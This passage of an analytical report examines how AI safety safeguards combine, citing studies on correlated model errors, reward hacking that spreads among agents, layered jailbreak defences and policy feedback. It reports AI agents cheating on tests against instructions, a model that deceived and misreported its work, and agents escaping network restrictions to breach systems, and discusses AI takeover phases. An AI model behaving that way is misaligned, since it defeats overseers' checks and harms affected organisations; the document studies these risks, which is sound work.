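Dung and Mai check each technique against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The first is that developers will not or cannot bear the safety tax, the extra expense or lost performance that safety requires. The second is that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The third is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its makers' goals, starting early in its development. The fourth is that AI systems collude against their overseers.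 The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. The sixth is that checking work turns out to be little easier than doing it. The seventh is that a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to other situations.

The table gives their ratings, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

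| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
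| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

The asterisks mark three ratings that conflict with the paper's text. Dung and Mai conclude in the text that capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, since a system without goals might still manipulate people or develop goals as it improves. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion by the systems that work on its subtasks. The text is probably what they meant, at least on deception, because they later name Debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that avoid it.

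The difference between the table and the text affects their advice. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same as representation engineering, but four in the text. It also has a high safety tax, so the case for it looks considerably weaker than the table suggests.

The three cheapest training methods share nearly all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and human feedback differs only in being safe from collusion, because people give all the ratings. Dung and Mai trace this overlap to a shared process in which developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then adjust it using examples and feedback. Applying all three methods may therefore add much less protection than three methods with independent weaknesses would.

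Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair. Deception could defeat representation engineering, but if Debate works, one system can expose another's deception. Representation engineering seems safe from four of Debate's weaknesses. For instance, it needs no human to follow an argument between superhuman debaters, and it might detect emergent misalignment, which researchers have linked to identifiable activity inside models. Only dangerous generalisation threatens both, though Dung and Mai omit it from their summary of representation engineering's weaknesses after including it in their table and earlier text. It is uncertain whether developers can combine the two, because Debate was conceived as part of how a system acquires its abilities and nobody has shown it working in a leading general-purpose model.

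Dung and Mai call Debate and representation engineering "complementary", but that does not make them complements as defined by the interaction term. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 20%, and Debate would prevent half the cases and representation engineering the other half. Each alone lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and together they lower it by 20, so the interaction term is zero. If both prevented the same half, together they would lower it by only 10 points, and the term would be −10. Techniques that cover each other's gaps avoid the usual loss from overlap, but their combined reduction is still only the sum of their separate reductions.

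All of these ratings are judgements that Dung and Mai reached by reasoning about how each technique works, citing experiments where they existed. They describe the analysis as exploratory and did not measure any correlations. A "yes" could mean a 5% or a 95% chance of failure, and two techniques with a "yes" in the same column need not fail on the same occasion. In the capability column, for example, human feedback fails once people can no longer judge a model's work, however gradually that point arrives. Weak-to-strong generalisation is at risk mainly if capability jumps so far that the old model can't usefully supervise the new one. A slow rise to superhuman ability might therefore cause human feedback to fail but not weak-to-strong generalisation.

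### Errors that language models share

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes as each other, mostly on test questions rather than in safety failures. The results are most relevant to plans to have one AI system check another, since the checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this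 agreement presumably arises because certain wrong options would tempt almost anyone, but whatever the cause, a second model fails as a check when it makes the same error as the first.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The researchers had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, against 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

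How much evidence does a panel of such judges provide? If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to ten judges, made by giving five openly available models two kinds of instructions each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

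The most capable judges did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With this correlation and an error rate of 8%, the formula for two layers gives almost the same ratio, 7.4. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

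Correlations are high on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Its explanations include similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. Mistakes in the answer key would make the models look more alike than they are.

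With three or more layers, even accurate pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, so that any two fail together 3.7% of the time. The chance that all three fail could still be anywhere from zero, if no case defeats more than two layers, to 3.7%, if every case that defeats two also defeats the third.

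Some problems seem to be hard for every AI model, and comparing models two at a time understates how common these problems are. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model was wrong on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks.

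### Failures that spread

Correlation can also arise because one failure causes the next. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that a safeguard can be reliable when an agent works alone but fail when it is among other agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

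Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. As a rough illustration, if two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.5% of cases. If the second agent first saw the other's accepted cheat and then copied it 94% of the time, both would cheat in 6.6% of cases.

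Catching a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The same reviewer would presumably have caught most of these copies, so the danger is greatest where reviewers check only part of the work. After Vaid planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

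The experiments also suggest that two safeguards on the same route can be complements. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 64% to 21%, a fall of 43 points. When the record did label it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with about 96% without one, a difference of only about 14 points. These rates come from several experiments, so the exact difference is uncertain, but warnings and withholding acceptance each appear to work better when combined with the other. The rule that layers are substitutes assumes that strengthening one does not change the others' failure rates, but here marking bad work as accepted made the warning less effective.

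These results may not generalise, because most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent working from their notes was only slightly more likely to cheat than one whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

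Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether bad behaviour spread between agents or came from a tendency they shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It adds that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, separating them would have helped less than the experiments suggest, because many were already inclined to cheat.

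### The value of a less correlated safeguard

When failures are correlated, a new layer's overall reliability can be a poor guide to how often it will catch what the other layers miss.

Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 10% of the time and can add only one more. The first candidate also fails 10% of the time, but its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the existing safeguard. The second fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard.

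| Hypothetical addition | Fails overall | Fails when the existing safeguard has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable but correlated | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Less reliable but independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The second candidate is three times as likely to fail as the first, but it saves 7 points rather than 4.5. It would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached 55%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research on techniques with unusual failure modes should often take priority over research on more reliable techniques that fail in familiar ways.

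There is some experimental support for this, though adding a different model helps only if it is also reasonably accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models err independently, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. This no longer holds when their errors are correlated. On medical questions, the paper's method chose two OpenAI models, then a Qwen model over more accurate OpenAI ones. Its five-model team was wrong 16.3% of the time, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rival method that favoured diversity more strongly added much weaker models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

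Hossain and colleagues got mixed results when they added five weaker judges to a panel of six frontier ones. The weaker judges' errors correlated at only 0.07 with the frontier judges' errors, and the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of comparisons, the panel's majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5% accuracy, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves. On another set, the mixed panel did best.

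These experiments probably understate the value of diversity in a defence, because they combine models by vote or a similar rule. Weak models can outvote a strong one, which is impossible when any single layer can stop a catastrophe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A legal adviser can't benefit from that last figure without knowing which model to believe, whereas a developer that halts a system whenever any monitor raises an alarm doesn't need to know. However, every added monitor adds false alarms, and a very unreliable one may cause so many that people start to ignore the alarms.

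## What has been measured when safeguards are combined

The interaction terms so far came from assumed failure rates. To measure one in a real system, researchers run a factorial test, which records the failure rate in all four cases. Suppose a test of safeguards A and B gives the same results as the report's first example. The model gives dangerous help in 20% of trials with neither safeguard, 12% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 8.4% with both, so the interaction term is −2.4 points.

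A developer can't tell how much safeguards A and B overlap without testing the unprotected system. Removing one safeguard at a time from the full set would show only that failures rise by 5.6 points without A and by 3.6 without B. These are last-in contributions, meaning what each safeguard adds when all the others are already in place. They sum to 9.2 points, although the pair prevents 11.6.

### Why interactions are expensive to measure

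An interaction term combines four uncertain numbers, so it is more uncertain than the effect of a single safeguard. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out by how much. Suppose there are N trials, divided equally among the four cases, and results within each case vary with standard deviation σ. The main effect of A is its average effect across trials with and without B. It compares one half of the trials with the other half, so its standard error is

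√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction compares four groups of N/4 trials, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many trials. If it is half as large, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, it needs sixteen times as many.

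The multiple is smaller if we compare the interaction with the effect of A when B is absent. Estimating that effect uses only half of the trials, so its standard error is larger, and the interaction's standard error is only √2 times that. Detecting the interaction then takes twice as many trials if it is the same size as that effect, and eight times as many if it is half the size.

In the hypothetical example, a test needs about 800 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting A's average effect of 6.8 points by the usual standard of statistical significance. It needs about 25,000 trials to have the same chance of detecting the interaction of −2.4 points.

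Small tests can also miss interactions or exaggerate them. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. In Gelman's simulation of such a test, the interaction estimates that reached significance were on average more than three times the true size. A striking synergy between two safeguards therefore deserves some suspicion if it comes from a small study.

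Running 25,000 prompts through a model is affordable, so the number of trials is not always the main obstacle in AI experiments. But if the safeguards are training methods, each combination requires a separately trained model, and the number of combinations doubles with each added safeguard. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes meant to improve the performance of small language models. Testing every combination would have required 32 configurations, so the researchers chose a balanced set of 16 and trained each of them twice. The largest gains mostly added up, and some smaller interactions appeared in both runs. Because the researchers tested only half of the combinations, they can't tell some effects apart, however often they repeat the runs.

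### Defences that undo one another

Much of the earlier work on combined defences used image classifiers and asked whether protection against one threat spoils protection against another. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 models on three sets of images. They paired three ways of proving ownership of a model or its data with two other protections:

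- A watermark teaches the model odd answers to certain images, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy.
- Radioactive data carries faint marks that reveal which models trained on it.
- Dataset inference recognises a stolen model from how it treats the owner's training data.
- Differentially private training limits how much the model can learn from any single example, which protects the people in the data.
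- Adversarial training teaches the model to classify images correctly even when someone has altered them to fool it.

Three of the six pairs conflicted.

| Proof of ownership | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Conflict: recognition of the watermark falls from 97–99% to 12–36% | Conflict: accuracy on altered images falls by 7 to 18 points |
| Radioactive data | Weaker signal, but still usable | Conflict: the signal almost disappears |
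| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

Watermarking conflicts with private training because a watermark works only if the model memorises a few unusual examples, which private training is designed to prevent. When Szyller and Asokan exempted the watermark images from private training, recognition of the watermark recovered fully on two sets of images and to 67% on the third. However, they question whether the resulting models still meet the privacy guarantee.

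A defence against one threat can worsen another. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how seven defences affect eight risks. Adversarial training, for example, makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The survey attributes many of these side effects to changes in how much a model memorises or overfits its training data. Of the 56 pairs of a defence and a risk, 14 had no earlier research. The researchers tested two of those 14 and had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in both. In the terms used for catastrophes, such a defence narrows one route and widens another, so it could do net harm even without a second defence.

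*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tests two rules for predicting which defences will conflict, which could spare developers from testing every pair. The simpler rule is to apply each defence at a different stage: to the data, during training, or afterwards. The paper's own rule predicts a conflict if the later defence overwrites the earlier one's changes or removes a weakness on which the earlier one relies, as private training does to a watermark. Of 30 new pairs, drawn from 11 defences and tested on two sets of images, eight conflicted. The simpler rule identified none of the eight, while the paper's rule identified five and raised no false alarms about the other 22. Adjusting the settings later removed one of the three conflicts that the paper's rule had missed.

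Another miss involved pruning, which removes parts of a model that poisoned training data may have corrupted. On pictures of clothing, adversarial training had raised accuracy on altered images from 8% to 77%, but pruning afterwards lowered it to 46%. On pictures of faces, adversarial training had raised accuracy from zero to 37%, and pruning brought it back to zero. If pruning alone doesn't change accuracy on altered images, the interaction terms are about −31 and −37 points.

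The second safeguard removes protection that the first had provided, which is worse than overlap. Someone worried only about altered images would be better off with adversarial training alone than with both safeguards.

Most of these results don't provide an interaction term in the report's sense. A "conflict" means that a defence performs worse on its own measure when paired than when used alone. A watermark protects against theft and private training protects personal data, so their effects can't be added together without deciding how much each kind of harm matters.

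Later work extended the question to language models. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined three kinds of change to finished models: editing particular facts, removing unwanted knowledge, and compressing the model so that it needs less computing power. Compression made the other two less effective, and applying the changes in a different order substantially altered the results. If each safeguard multiplied risk by a fixed fraction, order would make no difference. *Amulet* (2025) gives researchers a common software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. According to the paper, a comprehensive evaluation of the underlying causes is still missing.

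### Two safeguards inside a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came close to a full factorial test. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used two safeguards. Filtering removed text on such topics before training, and circuit-breaking is additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. They compared models with neither safeguard, with each alone, and with both.

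Filtering withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as existing methods did. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, but models that also had circuit-breaking resisted doing so. The combination also did better than either safeguard alone against two other kinds of attack, and about as well on the remaining tests. The paper presents these comparisons mainly in graphs, so the direction of the interaction is clearer than its size.

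Safeguards that cover different attacks can be complements if attackers choose their method. Suppose one safeguard blocks only the first of two attacks and another blocks only the second. An attacker who can use either will switch to whichever still works, so neither safeguard stops the attacker without the other. The earlier example of Debate and representation engineering had no interaction because it left out this switching.

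Attackers can also combine methods, and none of O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood a combined attack. Testing against one attack at a time would have made the pair of safeguards look stronger than it was. However, the researchers point out that a model adds little danger by using documents that a person could find and read. Their models were small, had no chatbot training, and answered mostly multiple-choice questions, so the results are better evidence of how the two safeguards work than of how well they would protect a leading model.

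O'Brien and colleagues also tested a third measure, teaching a model false facts about biology, which they expected to strengthen the effect of filtering. They found no convincing improvement, and filtered models trained on the false documents often scored higher on the tests of dangerous knowledge. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions, in which case the models may not have become more dangerous.

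Filtering can even weaken a later safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. These models were sometimes easier to misuse than models given the same safety training without the filtering. One possible explanation is that a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime, but not to precise scientific knowledge. If they are right, whether filtering helps or hinders safety training depends on what the developer filters out.

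In Vaid's experiments with cheating agents, warnings and withheld acceptance were complements, with an interaction term roughly estimated at +29 points.

### Safeguards stacked around a language model

Developers can also place safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, around a finished model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven such safeguards separately and then together, using 100 harmful requests and repeating each attack three times. They chose Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, because they could study shared failures only if the safeguards sometimes failed.

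The unprotected model gave harmful answers in 74% of attempts. One safeguard, a separate AI model that checks both requests and answers, lowered this to 3%. Another, which compares the model's responses to slightly altered copies of a prompt, lowered it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. Adding the other six to the AI checker could therefore lower the rate by at most another 3 percentage points. Under a second kind of attack, the checker let through 19%, so the other safeguards could prevent more. The value of an additional safeguard depended on the kind of attack as well as on the existing defences.

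Without the checker, the six remaining safeguards failed together in 57% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had also predicted a rate of 47% from the separate tests, by assuming that a request would get through the stack only if it had got through every safeguard separately. Some of the gap is probably due to luck, since an attack that works once may not work again, and the prediction required it to work six times.

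The same results are too imprecise to show whether the safeguards are complements or substitutes. The six separate reductions add up to about 10 points and the joint reduction was about 17, which would make the safeguards mild complements. But the unprotected failure rate alone has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the calculation combines eight such rates. Three hundred attempts per case are enough to identify the one strong safeguard but far too few to measure how the weak ones interact.

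When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, the successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Pairs of different safeguards, excluding the AI checker, had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly above 0.62. Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for some requests being easier to get answered than others. A correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence that their designs share a flaw, and replacing one with a different design might not reduce the correlation much.

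All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, more than the 60% predicted from testing each one separately. A developer that relied on the separate tests would have underestimated how unusable the whole system would be. Few companies would deploy a system that refused most harmless requests of this kind, however much it improved safety.

Separate tests leave just as much uncertainty about systems that check the actions of AI agents. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether hand-written rules and AI judges miss the same harmful actions. In an earlier test, the rules missed 52.9% of cases, while three AI judges were between 83.6% and 85.2% accurate. If a judge misses 15% of the harmful actions, the rules and the judge together could miss from 0% to 15% of them, or about 8% if their misses are independent. Only a test of both on the same actions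 can narrow that range.

### From test results to catastrophic risk

Researchers count harmful answers, correct answers to questions about dangerous biology, or cheating on programming tasks. They can't observe catastrophes, the outcome that matters most, in these experiments, so they have to judge how the counts relate to the probability of one. The size of an interaction between safeguards is rarely the same for that probability as for the counts, and sometimes its sign differs too.

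Retries alone can reverse the sign of the interaction between two safeguards. Suppose a single attempt to misuse a model succeeds 40% of the time, and each safeguard halves that rate. An attacker makes ten independent attempts and needs only one success.

| Hypothetical safeguards | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 99.4% |
| A alone | 20% | 89.3% |
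| B alone | 20% | 89.3% |
| Both | 10% | 65.1% |
| Interaction term | −10 points | +14 points |

The safeguards are substitutes when an attacker makes a single attempt but complements over a whole campaign. A persistent attacker nearly always gets through either safeguard alone, so neither reduces risk much without the other. If every success rate were a hundredth as large, the interaction term for ten attempts would be about −1 point, and the safeguards would be substitutes again. Before treating a test result as evidence about risk, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make.

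Rare failures also increase the number of trials needed to detect an interaction. In the first example, where the unprotected system failed 20% of the time, it took about 25,000 trials. If all four failure rates were a hundredth as large, it would take about 3 million. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attacks on Llama 2, a better-protected model, the attacks succeeded too rarely to estimate precisely how the failures were related. Interactions are therefore hardest to measure in the systems whose safeguards work best. Researchers can deliberately weaken these systems first, but a weakened system may fail for different reasons.

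Evidence about the mechanism behind a result is more likely to apply to other models than the measured percentages are. If private training erases watermarks because it prevents memorisation, developers have reason to expect problems with any watermark that relies on memorisation. A single attack that defeats two safeguards together disproves the claim that one will always catch what the other misses, even if nobody knows how often real attackers would use it. Failing to find such an attack is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a more skilled attacker might find one.

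Some interventions can't be tested factorially. To measure how a treaty interacts with a liability law, for example, researchers would need to observe the same world with both, with each one alone, and with neither. Technical safeguards can be tested this way, but the experiments hold the developer's behaviour fixed, whereas a real developer might respond to a second safeguard by releasing a more dangerous model or spending less on the first.

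## How companies and governments respond to safety work

A safety technique reduces risk only if developers use it, and having it may change what else they do. Governments react too, often to visible accidents. These reactions can make two interventions complements or substitutes even if they would show no interaction in a laboratory test.

### Effectiveness and adoption

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and an alignment method cuts the risk from any developer that uses it by a quarter. If the developers who adopt it account for 40% of the risk, the method lowers the total risk by 20 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 2 percentage points.

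| Hypothetical saving (points) | 40% adoption | 80% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Method removes 25% of risk** | 2 | 4 |
| **Method removes 50% of risk** | 4 | 8 |

Research that doubles the method's effectiveness adds 2 points, and a policy that doubles adoption also adds 2. Doing both adds 6, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction term is +2. If the baseline risk is r, raising effectiveness by x and adoption by y gives an interaction term of r·x·y, which is positive whenever both improve. The method reduces risk only if it works and is adopted, whereas each of two layers of defence can reduce risk without the other.

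Adoption here means the share of the risk that a method covers, not the share of companies that use it. If the most careless developers adopt last, a method that 80% of companies use may cover much less than 80% of the risk.

Adoption depends partly on a method's safety tax, the usefulness a company loses by adopting it. Suppose the total risk is 20 points. A method that halves adopters' risk, but has such a high tax that adopters account for only 20% of the total, removes 2 points. A method with a low tax that cuts adopters' risk by a quarter, and whose adopters account for 80% of the total, removes 4. Because effectiveness and adoption multiply, lowering a method's tax is worth more if the method works well. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but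 possibly not the main one.

Two ways of raising adoption can be substitutes for each other. Suppose 40% of companies use the method that removes half the risk. Compared with that starting point, a cheaper version that raises adoption to 80% reduces risk by 4 points, and a law that requires everyone to use the method reduces it by 6. Doing both also reduces it by 6, so the interaction term is −4. But if legislators would pass the law only once the method is cheap, the two are complements.

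Treaties depend on verification in a similar way. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose technical progress creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably observe whether others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. Better monitoring helps when firms would stop if their rivals did, but does little when they would carry on regardless. Evidence that persuades firms of the danger therefore complements technology that lets them check on one another.

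### Tests that someone acts on

A safety test reduces risk only if a bad result changes a decision. Suppose a test catches 40% of dangerous models and developers withhold half of the models it catches, so that 20% of dangerous models never reach the public. Doubling either the catch rate or the withholding rate raises that share to 40%, and doubling both raises it to 80%.

OpenAI provided a rare public example of a safety tax in September 2026, when it gave up a more capable product by dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety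 concerns* adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle.

The decision required both a test that could detect the problem and a company willing to lose a release over it. It is much less clear how much risk the decision removed, because nobody knows what the model would have done in public use. Withholding a model from customers also does nothing about risks inside the company. Mint notes that many publicly known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release.

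One of these incidents shows how a slow response can waste fast detection. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes, while a faster response could have saved far more time.

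### Work that companies would have done anyway

The EA Forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (September 2026) argued that much safety work achieves less than it seems to because others adjust to it. It starts from the premise that AI companies have commercial reasons to care about safety, since accidents damage their brands and invite lawsuits and regulation. A company that cares only about profit will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent there brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

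Suppose such a company plans to spend $100 million on making its agents follow instructions, and a charity then pays for $30 million of equally useful work. The company can cut its own spending to $70 million, which leaves the total unchanged. It may spend the money it saves on building more capable systems, so the charity's work could do slight harm. According to the post, this harm is minor because companies' safety budgets are small. Charitable funders can displace one another's spending in much the same way.

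The same reasoning applies to a person who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway. But the post acknowledges that someone who cares about catastrophic risk may do the job better, for example by refusing to hide a problem and leave the model deceptive. It also accepts that some companies may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, and that the argument hardly applies to work with little commercial value.

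The argument is strongest for work that closely resembles what a company already plans to do. If the company in the example would have spent only $10 million, it can withdraw at most that much, so the charity's $30 million raises the total by at least $20 million. Outside work can also make companies spend more. Researchers who discover an unknown flaw, or build a tool that makes safety work more productive, increase what the company gets for its next dollar of safety spending. The post offers no budget data to settle whether companies cut or raise their spending in response.

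### Fewer warning signs

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that safety work no company would have funded may still lose some of its effect later because of how people react to accidents. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety effort, including regulation. That effort prevents accidents, so awareness fades and effort falls again. The post compares this process to a thermostat. The process is not guaranteed to settle at a safe level, because people respond to the accidents they see, and a deceptive AI system might cause none until it was too late to stop.

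The post's main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking abilities, which the company ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

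OpenAI responded with tighter network restrictions, new monitoring and outside reviews, which fits the post's claim that accidents lead to more safety effort. This response is weaker evidence for the other half of the cycle, in which successful safety work makes people complacent.

A simple model shows how strong the feedback must be to cancel safety work. Suppose each unit of effort prevents b accidents, and each accident prompts k units of new effort. One extra unit from outside then raises total effort by

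1 / (1 + kb) units.

If kb is 1, half of the outside contribution remains, and if kb is 9, a tenth remains. People offset the contribution completely only if they keep adjusting their effort until accidents return to a fixed level they tolerate.

The post combines this feedback with three phases of AI capability. In the first, AI systems are too weak to take over the world even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could take over without AI control, meaning measures such as monitoring and restricted access that limit what a misaligned system can do. In the third, no control measures are enough, and only systems that share human goals or accept correction are safe. The post suggests that preventing accidents in the first phase may be slightly harmful, because a frightening but contained accident could lead to a treaty. It therefore recommends researching control but not yet using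 it in companies. It favours funding policy advocacy, treaty verification and ambitious alignment research, none of which makes early accidents much less visible.

The post concedes a good deal:

- The adjustment is slow and uneven, and governments may do too little or too much.
- Nobody knows when the early phase will end, and it could be soon.
- Neglecting safety might cause small accidents that prompt companies to prevent the large ones.
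- Technology companies may answer more advocacy with more lobbying.

One objection to welcoming warning signs is that accidents hurt people and may not stay contained. The post's example of a useful warning is an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control, breaks into data centres and is eventually contained, but nobody could guarantee containment in advance.

Suppose such an accident has a 30% chance of producing a law that lowers later catastrophic risk by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 1.5 points. If the accident also has a 10% chance of producing a bad law that raises the risk by 5 points, the expected reduction falls to 1 point. Letting the accident happen is then a mistake if it has more than a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe itself, even before we count its other victims.

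Accidents may also fail to produce good policy. The post suggests that countries would be better prepared for pandemics now if well-funded groups had been lobbying for this before Covid-19. If so, even a disaster on that scale was not enough by itself. Accidents and advocacy would then be complements, which supports funding advocacy but weakens the case for letting accidents happen where no one is ready to use them to push for better policy.

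Some control measures also make problems more visible. Monitoring caught the agent that reached a public chatbot in September, and OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models. The GPT-6.1 Astra tests produced a widely reported warning without an attack on anyone. Delaying monitoring to get more warning signs could therefore backfire. The post's argument is more plausible for measures that stop bad behaviour without recording it.

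### Risk compensation

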